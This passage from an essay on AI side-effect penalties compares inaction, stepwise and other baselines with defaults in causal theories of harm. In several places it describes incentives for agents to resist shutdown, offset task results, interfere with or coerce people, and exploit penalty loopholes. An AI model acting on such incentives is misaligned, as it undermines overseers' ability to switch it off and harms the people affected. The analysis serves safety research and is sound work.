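Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to protect the results of the task. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the task is done, instead of once on completion. Vika considers this a reasonable demand on the designer, because the reward is supposed to describe what the agent should do, while the penalty covers what it shouldn't.

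The vase belt shows how large the reward has to be. As before, suppose the vase breaks at step 4 if the agent does nothing, and at step 6 if the agent takes it off the belt and puts it back. The agent now earns w for each of the 20 steps at which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward of 50.

| What the agent does | Steps with a whole vase | Steps that differ from the inaction baseline | Score |
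|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the vase off and leaves it off | 20 | 17 | 20w − 17β |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back | 5 | 2 | 5w − 2β |
| Never moves | 3 | 0 | 3w |

Leaving the vase off beats both alternatives whenever w is greater than β. Vika suggests a reward of 1 for each state with an intact vase. In this example, that reward removes the incentive to offset only if β is below 1.

Lindner and colleagues object that the states after completion may have bad side effects. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent pursue those states despite the side effects. If w is 1 and β is 0.4, the agent gains 0.6 at every step from rescuing the vase, and it would still gain 0.2 if the rescue broke a second vase. This objection isn't decisive, because any penalty that a reward can outweigh allows some damage. But the designer has a narrower range of values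 to choose from for β, since w now has to outweigh the penalty for the task's own effects.

Their other objections are harder to answer. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. A taxi, for example, earns something on every trip and is never done. Also, an agent that keeps receiving reward after completing its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, which is a serious drawback in a method meant to make agents safer. An agent shut down after step 5 of the vase example would lose 15 steps of reward, whereas one that had already received a single reward of 50 would lose none.

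### Restarting the baseline

Where such a reward isn't feasible, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The baseline is then the state that would hold if the agent had done nothing since its last reward. On the vase belt, the agent receives its 50 at step 1, when the vase is already off the belt, so the vase stays whole in the restarted baseline. Leaving it off scores 50 and putting it back scores 50 − 15β. At the red light, the agent hasn't received any reward yet, so the baseline is still a car parked at A, and the agent has a reason to stop.

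A restart could hide delayed effects. If the agent leaves the front door open and reaches the shop before the wind picks up, its reward makes the open door part of the new baseline. Vika therefore keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. The agent would then receive a penalty at the shop for the vase that the wind will break, a penalty it could have avoided by closing the door on its way out.

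The method also requires rewards to be rare. Suppose the designer adds a small reward for every metre the car travels, to help the agent learn. The baseline then restarts just before the light, with the car already moving, and the accident is the default again. If the agent receives a reward at every step, the restarted baseline is the same as the stepwise baseline. Tasks with continuous rewards are therefore a problem for this version too, although Lindner and colleagues raise them only as an objection to the other version. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that designers need a new baseline that would prevent unwanted offsetting and allow the rest.

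Starting the baseline at deployment also creates a technical difficulty. Standard reinforcement learning is simpler when the reward depends only on the current state and action. A stepwise penalty fits this pattern because the previous state is enough to compute its baseline, but the inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed. To avoid this, Vika suggests that the designer could either pick one state at random from the initial inaction rollout and use it as the baseline throughout, or compute a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction.

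Comparing whole policies would distinguish the careful driver from the reckless one before either left A, because it predicts what each will do at the light. However, it needs a complete model of the environment, as Vika acknowledges in the comments on her post. An inaction rollout only needs a model of what happens after no-ops.

### Whether the agent keeps to its plan

Stuart Armstrong comments on Vika's post that it shows the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan and later prefers a different one without learning anything new. Whether the driver at the red light is inconsistent depends on how it evaluates its plans.

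Suppose the agent compares each plan's outcome with what would happen if it did nothing from now on, where "now" moves forward as it drives. At A, doing nothing leaves the pedestrian unhurt. A plan to stop at the light has a deviation of 0 and a plan to run it has a deviation of 1, so the agent sets off intending to stop. At the light, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian. If the penalty counts every difference, stopping has a deviation of 1 and running the light has a deviation of 0, so the agent switches to running it. At A, the agent would have given up some reward for a device that forces the car to stop at red lights, but at the light it would give up some reward to disable that device.

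Each stepwise penalty in the table depends only on the previous state and the action, as an ordinary reward does. An agent that maximizes the total of such rewards, with the same discount factor throughout, therefore has no reason to abandon its plan unless it learns something. When it leaves A, it already intends to run the light, so its plan is consistent but bad from the start. Armstrong's description fits an agent that restarts the comparison whenever it plans. The inaction baseline also gives consistent plans if the starting point stays fixed at deployment, but not if the agent treats every new plan as a new deployment.

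### Letting go of the wheel

Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is dangerous in any task that needs continuous control, whether or not the agent started it. A driver who does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline compares each steering action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. If the penalty counts every difference, the agent is penalized for each crash it avoids. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent can let go and crash without any penalty, because letting go is the no-op its action is compared with.

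The inaction baseline doesn't always help. It helped at the red light because the car was parked at deployment. If the agent is instead deployed at speed, taking over from a human driver, the inaction baseline contains a crash too.

Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a safe policy, under which the agent harms neither its environment nor itself. Doing nothing may be safe for a cleaning robot. For a car, experts could design a policy known to be safe, but this can take a long time and isn't always feasible. Lindner and colleagues consider the choice of a safe baseline an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use these penalties for continuous control.

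In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simpler policy to use as the baseline instead of inaction. This policy would represent what normally happens, and the agent would in effect try to improve on it. This could work on the motorway if the simple policy can keep a car in its lane. But the designer would then need an acceptable driving policy before the penalty could help produce a better one.

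### When every action looks large

In some environments, small actions have large consequences. The state after any action soon differs greatly from the state that would have followed a no-op, so both inaction baselines lead to large penalties for almost everything the agent does. Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent then does nothing unless the designer lowers the weight of the penalty enough to let it act, in which case it may cause real damage.

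For example, suppose every action changes the later weather enough to add 100 to the deviation, and breaking a vase adds 1 more. A task worth 50 is worth doing only if β is below 0.5. The extra penalty for the vase is then also below 0.5, so the agent will break it to take a shortcut worth 2.

The penalty prevents the agent from working normally if the actions with large effects are typical ones that it needs for many tasks, such as moving, but does little harm if they are unusual ones, such as firing an onboard weapon.

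The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. An agent with a crude model doesn't foresee that crossing a room will alter next month's weather, but one with a powerful physics simulator might. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a bad remedy, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

The designer could describe the environment more coarsely, as a sales forecaster might model groups of customers instead of individual customers. Lindner and colleagues see two difficulties with this. The environment is still just as sensitive, and some of the effects, such as changes in the weather, show up even in a coarse description. An advanced system might also benefit from changing its own representation of the world, and the designer would then lose control over how detailed it is.

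They leave it to the deviation measure to separate an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. Measures based on what the agent can still do might partly do this, since most goals are still achievable if it rains instead of being sunny. Armstrong thinks a penalty also needs information about what changes mean, because a pedestrian's death is bad and a pigeon taking off from the road is fine. Vika replies that hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than startling the pigeon, so the existing measures already distinguish the two. But she agrees that impact measures are unlikely to work without any such information, and thinks agents might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world.

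### What people expected the agent to do

AI safety researchers have also debated whether the natural comparison is with what people expected the agent to do. On a busy road, for example, the stepwise baseline compares what each driver does with what would happen if that driver fell into a coma at the wheel. That would cause crashes and an enormous traffic jam, so every other driver has a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive. If the baseline is what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who does fall into a coma has a large one.

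The inaction baseline doesn't involve comas, because it compares each driver with one who never left the garage. But if none of the other drivers had left, the road would be empty and you could drive at 120 miles an hour, so by this baseline they are affecting you all the time. It is also unclear when a human driver's period of inaction should begin, whereas in reinforcement learning the start of the episode is the obvious choice.

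However, expected conduct is also a counterfactual, so using it as a baseline requires a model of how the world would have gone if everyone had behaved as expected. Building that model takes a lot of information from people, who may find it hard to provide and may not have a definite expectation. We can be surprised by what someone does and still feel that we should have expected it. These difficulties matter less if the aim is only to describe what people experience as an impact, but a penalty needs a baseline that a computer can calculate.

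Expected conduct would be a good baseline in the cases above, if someone could calculate it. People expect a driver to stop at a red light and to keep steering on a motorway, and they expect anyone leaving the house to close the front door. But "expect" can mean "predict" or "require". Residents of a street where everyone speeds predict speeding without approving of it. If an agent's baseline were based on their prediction, it could speed without penalty.

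In a comment on Vika's post, adamShimi asks whether a baseline should take account of how good or bad the default outcome is. She answers that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which these methods try to avoid. The baseline is meant to leave out effects the agent didn't cause. By that standard, the stepwise baseline still fails at the red light, because it leaves out an accident that the agent did cause.

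The same commenter proposes comparing both options with the current state, since hitting a pedestrian is a bigger change than braking. Turner likes the idea but says it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. If the agent is running now and could keep running, letting someone switch it off counts as a large change.

### Baselines in newer methods

Newer methods answer some of these objections. Tong and colleagues' stepwise penalty would not discourage running the light, but their separate reward for helping another person might make the agent stop without any change to the baseline, because braking leaves the pedestrian better off than a no-op does.

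In Nayebi's symbolic inaction baseline, the world stays as it is. The accident therefore isn't part of the baseline, and hitting the pedestrian counts as a change, as does a crash on the motorway. But the risk of interference remains.

Overman and Bayati let the designer specify the baseline action, such as braking at a red light or staying in lane on a motorway. This deals with unsafe inaction if the designer knows a safe action for every situation, but that amounts to having the expert policy that Lindner and colleagues say isn't always feasible. Their penalty also compares overseers' scores instead of whole states, so harmless changes in the weather need not add to it if the overseers ignore them.

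None of these three methods meets all the objections. Krakovna has stopped working on impact measures. In a forum comment, she describes them as "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)", where "deconfusion" means clearing up confused concepts.

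## Whether defaults and baselines answer the same question

A causal theorist asking what killed the flowers and a designer asking what a robot did to a room both want to know how much of the outcome an agent caused. If these are the same question, then choosing a default is the same as choosing a baseline, and each field could use the other's answers.

Nobody seems to have set out the argument that defaults and baselines answer the same question, but both literatures contain its premises. We can attribute an outcome to an agent only by comparing what happened with an alternative. The equations of a causal model, or the dynamics of an agent's environment, determine what would follow from each alternative, but not which alternative to use. Both fields therefore have to add a reference point. On this argument, they face the same choice because they add it for the same purpose.

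### Why both fields have to add something

Defaults and baselines both answer a need for comparison. Tong and colleagues justify using a baseline by saying that good and bad are relative and have meaning only against a reference. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) takes the same position on harm, and its formal question includes a default action or policy as an input, just as researchers have to measure a medical treatment's effect against some other treatment. "Did the treatment harm the patient?" also involves a comparison, which can go unstated because the context usually makes it clear.

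In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) apply the theory of actual causation to autonomous systems, because they think there is a legal need to determine when such a system has harmed someone. Their definition of harm uses contrastive causation, in which one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. It also compares the value of the actual outcome with a default level, called the default utility. The definition therefore needs two reference points, one for the agent's action and one for the outcome.

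The dynamics also fairly clearly don't determine which default or baseline to use. The forest fire and the unpoisoned coffee have the same equation, yet most people judge them differently. On the AI side, Marklund and colleagues describe an environment by a table of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take. They have to add a separate table for how the environment changes when nobody deploys the agent, because the action tables don't imply it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, take the baseline policy as given and leave how to choose it to future work.

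Turner illustrates the difficulty with his own forest fire example. An agent might light a small fire in California in plain view, talk somebody into lighting it, incite somebody without meaning to, start a complicated chain of events that leads someone to light it, or set off a butterfly effect that ends in a spark. Turner asks at what point we could say that the agent didn't start the fire. In all five cases the fire happens if the agent acts and doesn't happen otherwise, so all five pass the but-for test. Turner's first impression is that we regard some effects as out of our hands because we are uncertain what our actions will lead to. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that could predict everything.

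### What a baseline is for

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna and colleagues, explains the baseline policy much as Krakovna did in her forum comment. The policy represents "what happens by default" and filters out bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause. This explanation is the best evidence that baselines and defaults serve the same purpose, because it sounds much like a theory of causation with a default.

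A small example from the same paper shows how the filter works. The method rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible. Each task is to reach a particular state, and it is worth γⁿ if the agent is n steps away from that state. The example has two states, which we can think of as sushi on a conveyor belt and sushi that somebody has eaten. The baseline policy moves from the first state to the second, and there is no way back. The agent can also stay in the first.

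An agent that lets the sushi go can complete only the second task, so if both tasks are equally likely, its average value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. An agent that keeps the sushi uneaten has completed the first task and is one step from the second, so with γ = 0.9 its average value is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. For each task, the filter counts the smaller of the agent's value and the value of an imaginary agent that has followed the baseline policy.

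| | Let the sushi go | Keep it uneaten |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| With the filter | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The imaginary agent can no longer reach uneaten sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by preserving it. In the gridworld version, the agent without a baseline took the sushi off the belt in every episode, and the agent with one never did. With a neural network in place of the exact calculation, the agent without a baseline took the sushi off the belt an average of 0.64 times per episode, compared with 0.05 for the agent with one.

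However, the explanation relies on the word "cause". People object when a baseline leaves out something the agent caused, as when the stepwise baseline leaves out the accident at the red light. They couldn't make this objection if "caused by the agent" only meant "different from the baseline", because then every baseline would filter out exactly what the agent didn't cause. A designer who makes it is judging the baseline by a view about causation they already hold.

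This supports the claim that the fields are connected, but it doesn't complete the argument. The premises establish that each field has to add a reference point, but not that both add the same one or use it in the same way.

### Matching the options

If the two choices are the same, each baseline should have a counterpart among the defaults. At first sight most of them do.

| In theories of causation | In side-effect penalties | What they have in common |
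|---|---|---|
| Values at a start time | Starting state | A past state that anyone can look up once somebody has picked the time |
| Undisturbed course | Inaction since deployment | How things would have gone without outside influence |
| What is usual, or what a rule requires | Expected conduct | How people predict or want others to behave |
| No obvious default | Stepwise inaction | See below |

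The idea of an undisturbed course is easier to apply to AI agents than to gardens. In the flower example, we couldn't say whether the heat or the watering was the disturbance, because we had no way to tell where the system ended. The designer of an AI agent doesn't have this problem, because the agent is the disturbance and everything else is the system.

Designers still have to decide what it means to remove the agent. Krakovna and colleagues use a policy of no-ops, but they mention an alternative by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who condition on the event that nobody ever turns the AI system on. The two baselines can differ. If the most likely reason for the agent to stay off is a power cut, then under conditioning the conveyor belt has probably stopped too, and the sushi never arrives. The no-op policy is an intervention on the agent alone, so the belt keeps running. The baselines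 agree when whatever keeps the agent off affects nothing else. Causal theorists also use interventions to construct counterfactual worlds, so the no-op policy is closer to their method.

Expected conduct, like normality, can mean either what is usual or what is required. Few designers of side-effect penalties use expected conduct as a baseline, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rules out the second meaning, because its baseline policy isn't meant to represent what ought to happen. Sarah McGrath's view that the neighbour's inaction killed the flowers only if she was supposed to water them therefore doesn't apply to a penalty of that kind.

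A purely descriptive baseline can still contain some information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons: people have already improved the state in which the agent starts, they may keep improving it, and evolution has fitted their preferences to the world they live in. For example, people want oxygen, and the air contains it even though nobody put it there for them.

### Whether stepwise inaction has a counterpart

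Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline is the but-for test applied to one act and its immediate result. The only default it needs is doing nothing, which it treats as the alternative to the act.

Rollouts make the penalty more like the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The penalty then depends on whether the action would make a difference if all later actions were no-ops, whatever the agent actually does later. The 2005 definition allows this supposition, just as it lets us suppose that the arsonist didn't drop his match. Halpern's modified definition allows it only if the agent really does nothing afterwards.

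But the Halpern-Pearl definition also requires the outcome to have happened, and a stepwise penalty with rollouts does not. Turner gives the example of an agent that pushes a vase off a table, certain that it can catch the vase, and then catches it. At the moment of the push, the rollout contains a broken vase, so the agent incurs a penalty for a breakage that never occurs. In an early proposal, he therefore counted an effect against an action only if it also appeared in the final outcome.

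Turner's rule would help at the red light too. If only the pedestrian's safety counts, accelerating away from A incurs a penalty of β if the car goes on to hit the pedestrian and no penalty if it stops. The agent therefore has a reason to stop. Borrowing one condition from the theory of actual causation removes a bad incentive that rollouts leave in place. But the agent must know how its whole plan will turn out before it can calculate the penalty for its first action, and Turner did assume an agent that could predict everything.

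The closest thing to a stepwise default in the causal literature is a default that depends on the circumstances. In one example, a dam holds after unusually heavy rain, and a town escapes a flood. If dams typically hold, a world in which this one breaks is less normal than the actual one, so the dam's holding doesn't count as a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest letting the default depend on the rain. It isn't atypical for a dam to break in such weather, so its holding can then count as a cause.

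A stepwise baseline also takes the present circumstances as given, including any that the agent's earlier actions produced. In the dam example, the dam did not cause the rain. But if an arsonist has soaked a forest in petrol, we should not treat the petrol as part of the forest's normal state when we ask what effect his match had.

### The sushi belt as a causal model

The match between a start-time default and a starting-state baseline looks exact, but it fails when we apply both to the sushi belt. Let B be 1 if the belt runs, K be 1 if the agent knocks the dish off, and E be 1 if the person eats the sushi. Then

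E = B × (1 − K).

This equation has the same form as the one for the flowers, D = H × (1 − W), with the belt in place of the hot weather and the agent in place of the neighbour. Suppose the agent leaves the dish alone and the person eats, so that (B, K, E) is (1, 0, 1). If the agent had knocked the dish off, the person would not have eaten. Leaving the dish alone therefore passes the but-for test as a cause of the meal, just as the neighbour's inaction does for the flowers' death.

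If we now take the situation at deployment as the default, B = 1 and K = 0 are typical, because the belt is running and the agent isn't knocking anything over. In the witness, (1, 1, 0), the agent knocks the dish off. This atypical action makes the witness less normal than the actual world, so leaving the dish alone was not a cause of the meal. We might also count E = 0 as typical, because the sushi was uneaten at the start. The witness is then more typical in E but less typical in K, so the two worlds are incomparable, and leaving the dish alone is still not a cause.

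A starting-state penalty for lost possibilities uses the same moment but gives the opposite result, because it charges the agent for the meal.

The causal theory tests whether the outcome depends on the action and whether the alternative is normal enough to consider. The start-time default matters only to the second test. A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline has no test of dependence, so it counts every change since the start, whether or not the agent caused it. The inaction baseline adds this test by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent. If a person would have eaten a meal anyway, the agent incurs no penalty for it, and the causal theory also finds that the agent did not cause it.

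### The vase put back on the belt

The inaction baseline does worse on the vase belt. Let T be 1 if the agent takes the vase off, R be 1 if it puts the vase back, and V be 1 if the vase eventually breaks. The equation is

V = max(1 − T, R),

and the agent has three courses open to it.

| Course | (T, R) | Does the vase break? |
|---|---|---|
| Never touches the vase | (0, 0) | Yes |
| Takes it off and leaves it off | (1, 0) | No |
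| Takes it off and puts it back | (1, 1) | Yes |

Suppose the agent takes the vase off the conveyor belt and then puts it back, and the vase breaks. Putting it back is a but-for cause of the breakage, because the vase would have survived if the agent had left it off. Leaving it off is presumably normal, so putting it back still counts as a cause when defaults are added. But an inaction baseline compares the agent's conduct with never touching the vase. The vase breaks in both cases, so the agent incurs no penalty for the breakage.

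Both methods treat not acting as the default for each of the agent's actions. They disagree because the but-for test returns one action to its default and holds the other at its actual value, while the inaction baseline returns both. We would get the penalty's answer from a causal model if we asked whether the agent's actions together, compared with not acting at all, made a difference to the vase.

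Both questions are reasonable. Somebody deciding whether the robot was worth deploying may want to know that the vase would have broken anyway, but that doesn't settle who broke it. If a man pulls a drowning swimmer into his boat and then throws him back to drown, we say the man killed him, even though the swimmer would have drowned without him.

Beckers and colleagues define harm using two reference points, which can keep these questions separate. Putting the vase back, rather than leaving it off, caused it to be broken rather than whole. Whether this harmed the owner depends on the default utility, which could be the value of a vase that was about to break or of one that somebody had just rescued. Their definition allows the alternative action and the default utility to be chosen separately, whereas an inaction baseline fixes both at once.

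The stepwise baseline with rollouts matches the causal verdict here because it penalizes the agent for putting the vase back, so the division isn't simply between philosophers and AI researchers. A baseline of inaction since deployment measures the effect of having the agent at all, while a stepwise inaction baseline measures the effect of each action.

### A ranking of worlds and a single state

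The two belt examples suggest a better mapping between the terms. An inaction baseline comes from intervening on the agent's actions, so the baseline state corresponds to the witness, and the default corresponds to the decision to use a no-op. The starting state is a moment in the actual past rather than an alternative to the present, so it isn't a witness, which explains why it failed as a baseline on the sushi belt.

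A normality ordering can admit several witnesses for the same event, whereas an impact penalty uses only one baseline state at each step, or one rollout from it. If that comparison is unsuitable, the penalty has no other to use.

A normality ordering can also leave two worlds unranked, which is how Halpern and Hitchcock dealt with the case of the unneeded antidote. An impact penalty must have a value even when the comparison is awkward, because the agent needs a reward at every step.

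A normality ordering does not measure how much damage a cause did, so a designer who used one would still need a deviation measure.

### Defaults for other people

A causal modeller gives every variable a default, including the actions of other people. A side-effect penalty usually has a default only for the agent's actions, with other people modelled as part of the environment.

Halpern and Hitchcock use a legal example to show what the extra defaults can do. Anne negligently spills petrol, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. In law, Anne is a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he meant to start it. Halpern and Hitchcock rank Bob's carelessness as the least atypical state of mind, Anne's negligence as more atypical, and malice as the most atypical.

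The best witness for Anne is a world in which she takes care and Bob behaves as he did. The best witness for Bob is a world in which he behaves properly and Anne is still negligent. The person with the more normal witness is the better cause, which is Anne if Bob was careless and Bob if he was malicious. Unlike the law, the theory still counts Anne as a cause to some degree when Bob is malicious, but her standing as a cause depends on his state of mind even though her own action is the same.

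Suppose a robot spills the petrol. In the inaction baseline, no petrol is spilled and no fire starts, whatever Bob intended. The robot therefore incurs the same penalty for the fire in both cases, and has the same reason to keep Bob away.

Turner calls an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from causing them. The inaction baseline prevents this on the sushi belt, where the person would have eaten anyway, but not when people respond to what the agent does. In one of Turner's examples, an agent pushes a vase to the left, which makes it possible for a person to break it, and the person decides to do so. The vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for the person's decision. It could avoid the penalty by controlling the person.

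Turner tried a comparison that doesn't hold the agent responsible for people's own choices. This removes the clinginess, but it lets the agent get people to do damage for it, using threats if necessary. He thought that distinguishing someone who breaks a vase at gunpoint from someone who freely decides to break it probably required value judgements about acceptable influence. The law makes such judgements openly, and Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of states of mind reflects them.

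To measure the harm of robbing someone apart from how other people react, *Counterfactual harm* instead ignores every causal path that runs through other people's actions. But someone has to specify which paths count, just as someone has to specify the default action. For the agent with the gun, the path through the other person's action matters most.

### A verdict and an incentive

Theories of actual causation are applied to events that have already happened. If a theory implies that leaving the dish alone caused the person's meal, we can call that a mistake and revise the default without affecting the meal. If an impact penalty is based on the same mistake, it gives the agent a reason to take the food away.

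For this reason, a baseline has to pass a test that a default does not. Krakovna and colleagues ask what the agent would do if it optimised only the side-effect term, with no task reward. If any policy then does better than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. They prove that their filter removes this incentive when the environment is deterministic. Nobody tests a normality ordering by asking whether the flowers' neighbour would behave well if she used it to minimise the number of things she caused.

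If a penalty passes the test and its baseline policy is to do nothing, an agent that cares only about that penalty can do no better than to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training with verifiable penalties, reports this as a failure. A policy trained on the penalty alone drifted into what the paper calls an "inaction trap", and its success rate fell to zero in every run. The paper recommends letting a reward for the outcome drive the agent and using the penalty only to influence how it gets there. It also recommends giving credit for the right behaviour, because without that credit the agents learned more slowly and less reliably.

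Another of the paper's rules is to penalise an agent only for what it does, never for what it fails to do. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore draw much the same distinction when they deny that omissions are causes. Their view is a claim about what causation is, so people exploiting it would not make it false, whereas the training rule is worth following only if agents behave better under it. A designer could consistently accept Beebee and Moore's view and still penalise an agent for standing by while someone drowned.

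People also respond to verdicts, so the contrast is not absolute. Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. If everyone expects her to fail, her failure may count as less of a cause, so she could escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be just as blameworthy, but that people would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her.

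The neighbour would have to let many flowers die before she benefited from this, and she would lose friends. A reinforcement learning agent can search for such loopholes much more easily, by trial and error over thousands of episodes. The agent on the vase belt learned to offset this way.

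## Comparing with one alternative action or with many

An agent sometimes escapes a penalty without finding a loophole, because the same damage would have happened by another route if it had done nothing, so the outcome doesn't differ from the inaction baseline. The but-for test fails in the same way in cases of preemption, such as Suzy and Billy both throwing at the bottle. David Lewis used such cases to argue that an event can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, and Beckers and colleagues say that everybody now accepts this.

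### The assassin and the backup

In an example Halpern and Hitchcock use, an assassin poisons a victim's drink and the victim dies. If the assassin hadn't done it, a backup would have. Let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the drink, R be 1 if the backup is ready to, B be 1 if the backup actually does, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The equations are

B = (1 − A) × R,
D = max(A, B).

In the actual world, (A, R, B, D) is (1, 1, 0, 1). Without the assassin's poison, the backup would add hers and the victim would still die, so the assassin's act fails the but-for test.

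Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, we can hold the backup's inaction fixed at B = 0. The victim then dies if the assassin poisons the drink and lives if he doesn't, so the assassin's act is a cause. Since B was actually 0, the 2005 version and the modified version agree. The backup's readiness isn't a cause under either version, for the same reasons that Billy's throw wasn't one, since she added no poison and his rock never hit the bottle.

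The 2005 version also allows another witness for the assassin, in which the backup was never ready. This helps if we add a normality ordering. It is odd for a ready backup to leave an unpoisoned drink alone, but a world with no backup and no poison is more normal than the actual one, so the assassin's act remains a cause.

### Spilled coffee on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues mention a driving case with the same structure, although they don't discuss it in terms of preemption. An agent is driving on a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, a stepwise inaction baseline doesn't penalize the spill, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash.

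To model this, let X be the driver's action, which is careful driving, careless driving or a no-op. Let C be 1 if the car crashes and S be 1 if the coffee spills. The equations are

C = 1 if X is a no-op, and 0 otherwise,
S = 1 if X is careless or C = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent drives carelessly and spills the coffee without crashing. The parts of the two stories then correspond.

| | Assassin | Winding road |
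|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Poisoned the drink | Drove carelessly |
| Outcome | The victim dies | The coffee spills |
| Waiting cause | The backup's poison | The crash |
| What makes the waiting cause ready | The backup is there | The road bends |

To see what the penalty does, suppose a spill adds 1 to the deviation and a crash adds 10. The table compares the state just after each action with two possible baselines.

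| Action | Against a no-op, counting every difference | Against a no-op, counting only losses | Against careful driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 11 |

If the penalty counts only losses relative to the no-op, the agent has no reason to protect the coffee. If it counts every difference, the agent has a small reason to spill the coffee, because spilling it makes the car more like the wreck in the baseline. Inaction rollouts don't help, because they all end in a crash. As in the motorway example, an inaction baseline helps only if the car was parked at deployment.

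The Halpern-Pearl definition counts the careless driving as a cause of the spill. We can show this in two ways. The first is to compare careless driving with a no-op while holding fixed that the car didn't crash (C = 0), just as we held fixed that the backup didn't act. The coffee then stays in the cup. The second is to compare careless driving with careful driving. The coffee then doesn't spill even with nothing held fixed, so the careless driving passes the ordinary but-for test.

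A designer could try to build the first method into a penalty by computing the no-op state without the crash, but someone would have to decide which events to leave out. Nayebi's symbolic inaction avoids that decision by freezing the whole world, but brings back the risk of interference. The second method needs only a better alternative action.

### Any alternative, within limits

A stepwise penalty compares action a only with the no-op, which the designer fixed in advance. The causal definition requires that some alternative a′ would have changed the outcome under some permitted way of holding other variables fixed. So a driver can't rebut the causal claim by showing that one particular alternative would have been just as bad.

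Allowing comparison with any alternative action can make too many actions count as causes. Suppose a careful driver's coffee goes cold on the way. He could have stopped at a café for a hot one, so driving on passes the but-for test as a cause of his having cold coffee. On the sushi belt, leaving the dish alone passed the test as a cause of the meal, because the agent could have knocked the dish off. If a penalty applied to every outcome that some other action would have changed, the agent would again have an incentive to interfere. In the causal theory, the normality ordering keeps such actions from counting as causes by ruling out witnesses that aren't at least as normal as the actual world.

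To apply the ordering to the winding road, suppose careful driving is typical, careless driving is less typical, and letting go of the wheel is least typical. As before, variables typically take the values their equations give them.

| Witness | Compared with the actual world | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful driving, no crash, no spill | The driver's action is more typical | Yes |
| No-op, no crash, no spill | The driver's action is less typical, and the car stays on a winding road with nobody steering | No |

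The ordering therefore selects careful driving. In the second witness, the car doesn't crash because the road has been made straight, which corresponds to removing the backup. But letting go of the wheel is still less typical than driving carelessly.

This result matches what Krakovna and colleagues wanted. They suggest that following the road would be a better baseline here, but warn that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task. The ordering doesn't remove that difficulty. It selected careful driving because we had judged careful driving to be typical. If most drivers take this road carelessly and we rank actions by frequency, careful driving becomes the less normal alternative. The careless driving then has no admissible witness and is not a cause of the spill. To get the right answer, the designer needs an ordering based on how people ought to drive, and a different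 one for a robot that carries boxes.

An ordering is easier to specify than a baseline policy in one respect. A designer may be confident that a smooth turn is more normal than a violent one without being able to say exactly how far to turn the wheel at each bend. But if the ordering allows several careful alternatives that leave different amounts of coffee in the cup, the designer must still choose one of them, average them or take the worst comparison.

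### Two definitions of harm

Definitions of harm can be used to test whether to fix the alternative action or leave it open, because harm requires both a cause and a standard for how well off somebody would or should have been. *Counterfactual harm*, by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, fixes a default action, while Beckers and colleagues leave the alternative action open and fix a default level of utility.

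Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a with outcome y as

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

Here ā is the default action and U is the affected person's utility. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that might have followed the default action, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability of each, given what actually happened. If there is no uncertainty, the harm is the utility the person lost because the agent didn't take the default action, or 0 if the person lost nothing.

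One of their examples shows why the formula depends on what actually happened. Half the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But treatment 1 kills no one, so its expected harm compared with no treatment is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

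An agent can then maximize U − λh, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. This has the same form as a task reward with a side-effect penalty. For sequential decisions, Richens and colleagues propose computing h at every step, with the standard treatment for the patient's current condition as the default action. This resembles a stepwise baseline with an expert policy in place of the no-op. Because their formula compares only the rewards at the current step, it would also miss harm that appears later.

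Beckers and colleagues give each outcome o a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 and add a default utility d. An action x harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: There is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

H2 uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, so we may hold other variables at their actual values when we replace x with x′. The harm is strict if it also satisfies H3, which requires that the person would have been no worse off if the agent had taken x′ and nothing had been held fixed.

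### The assassin under both definitions

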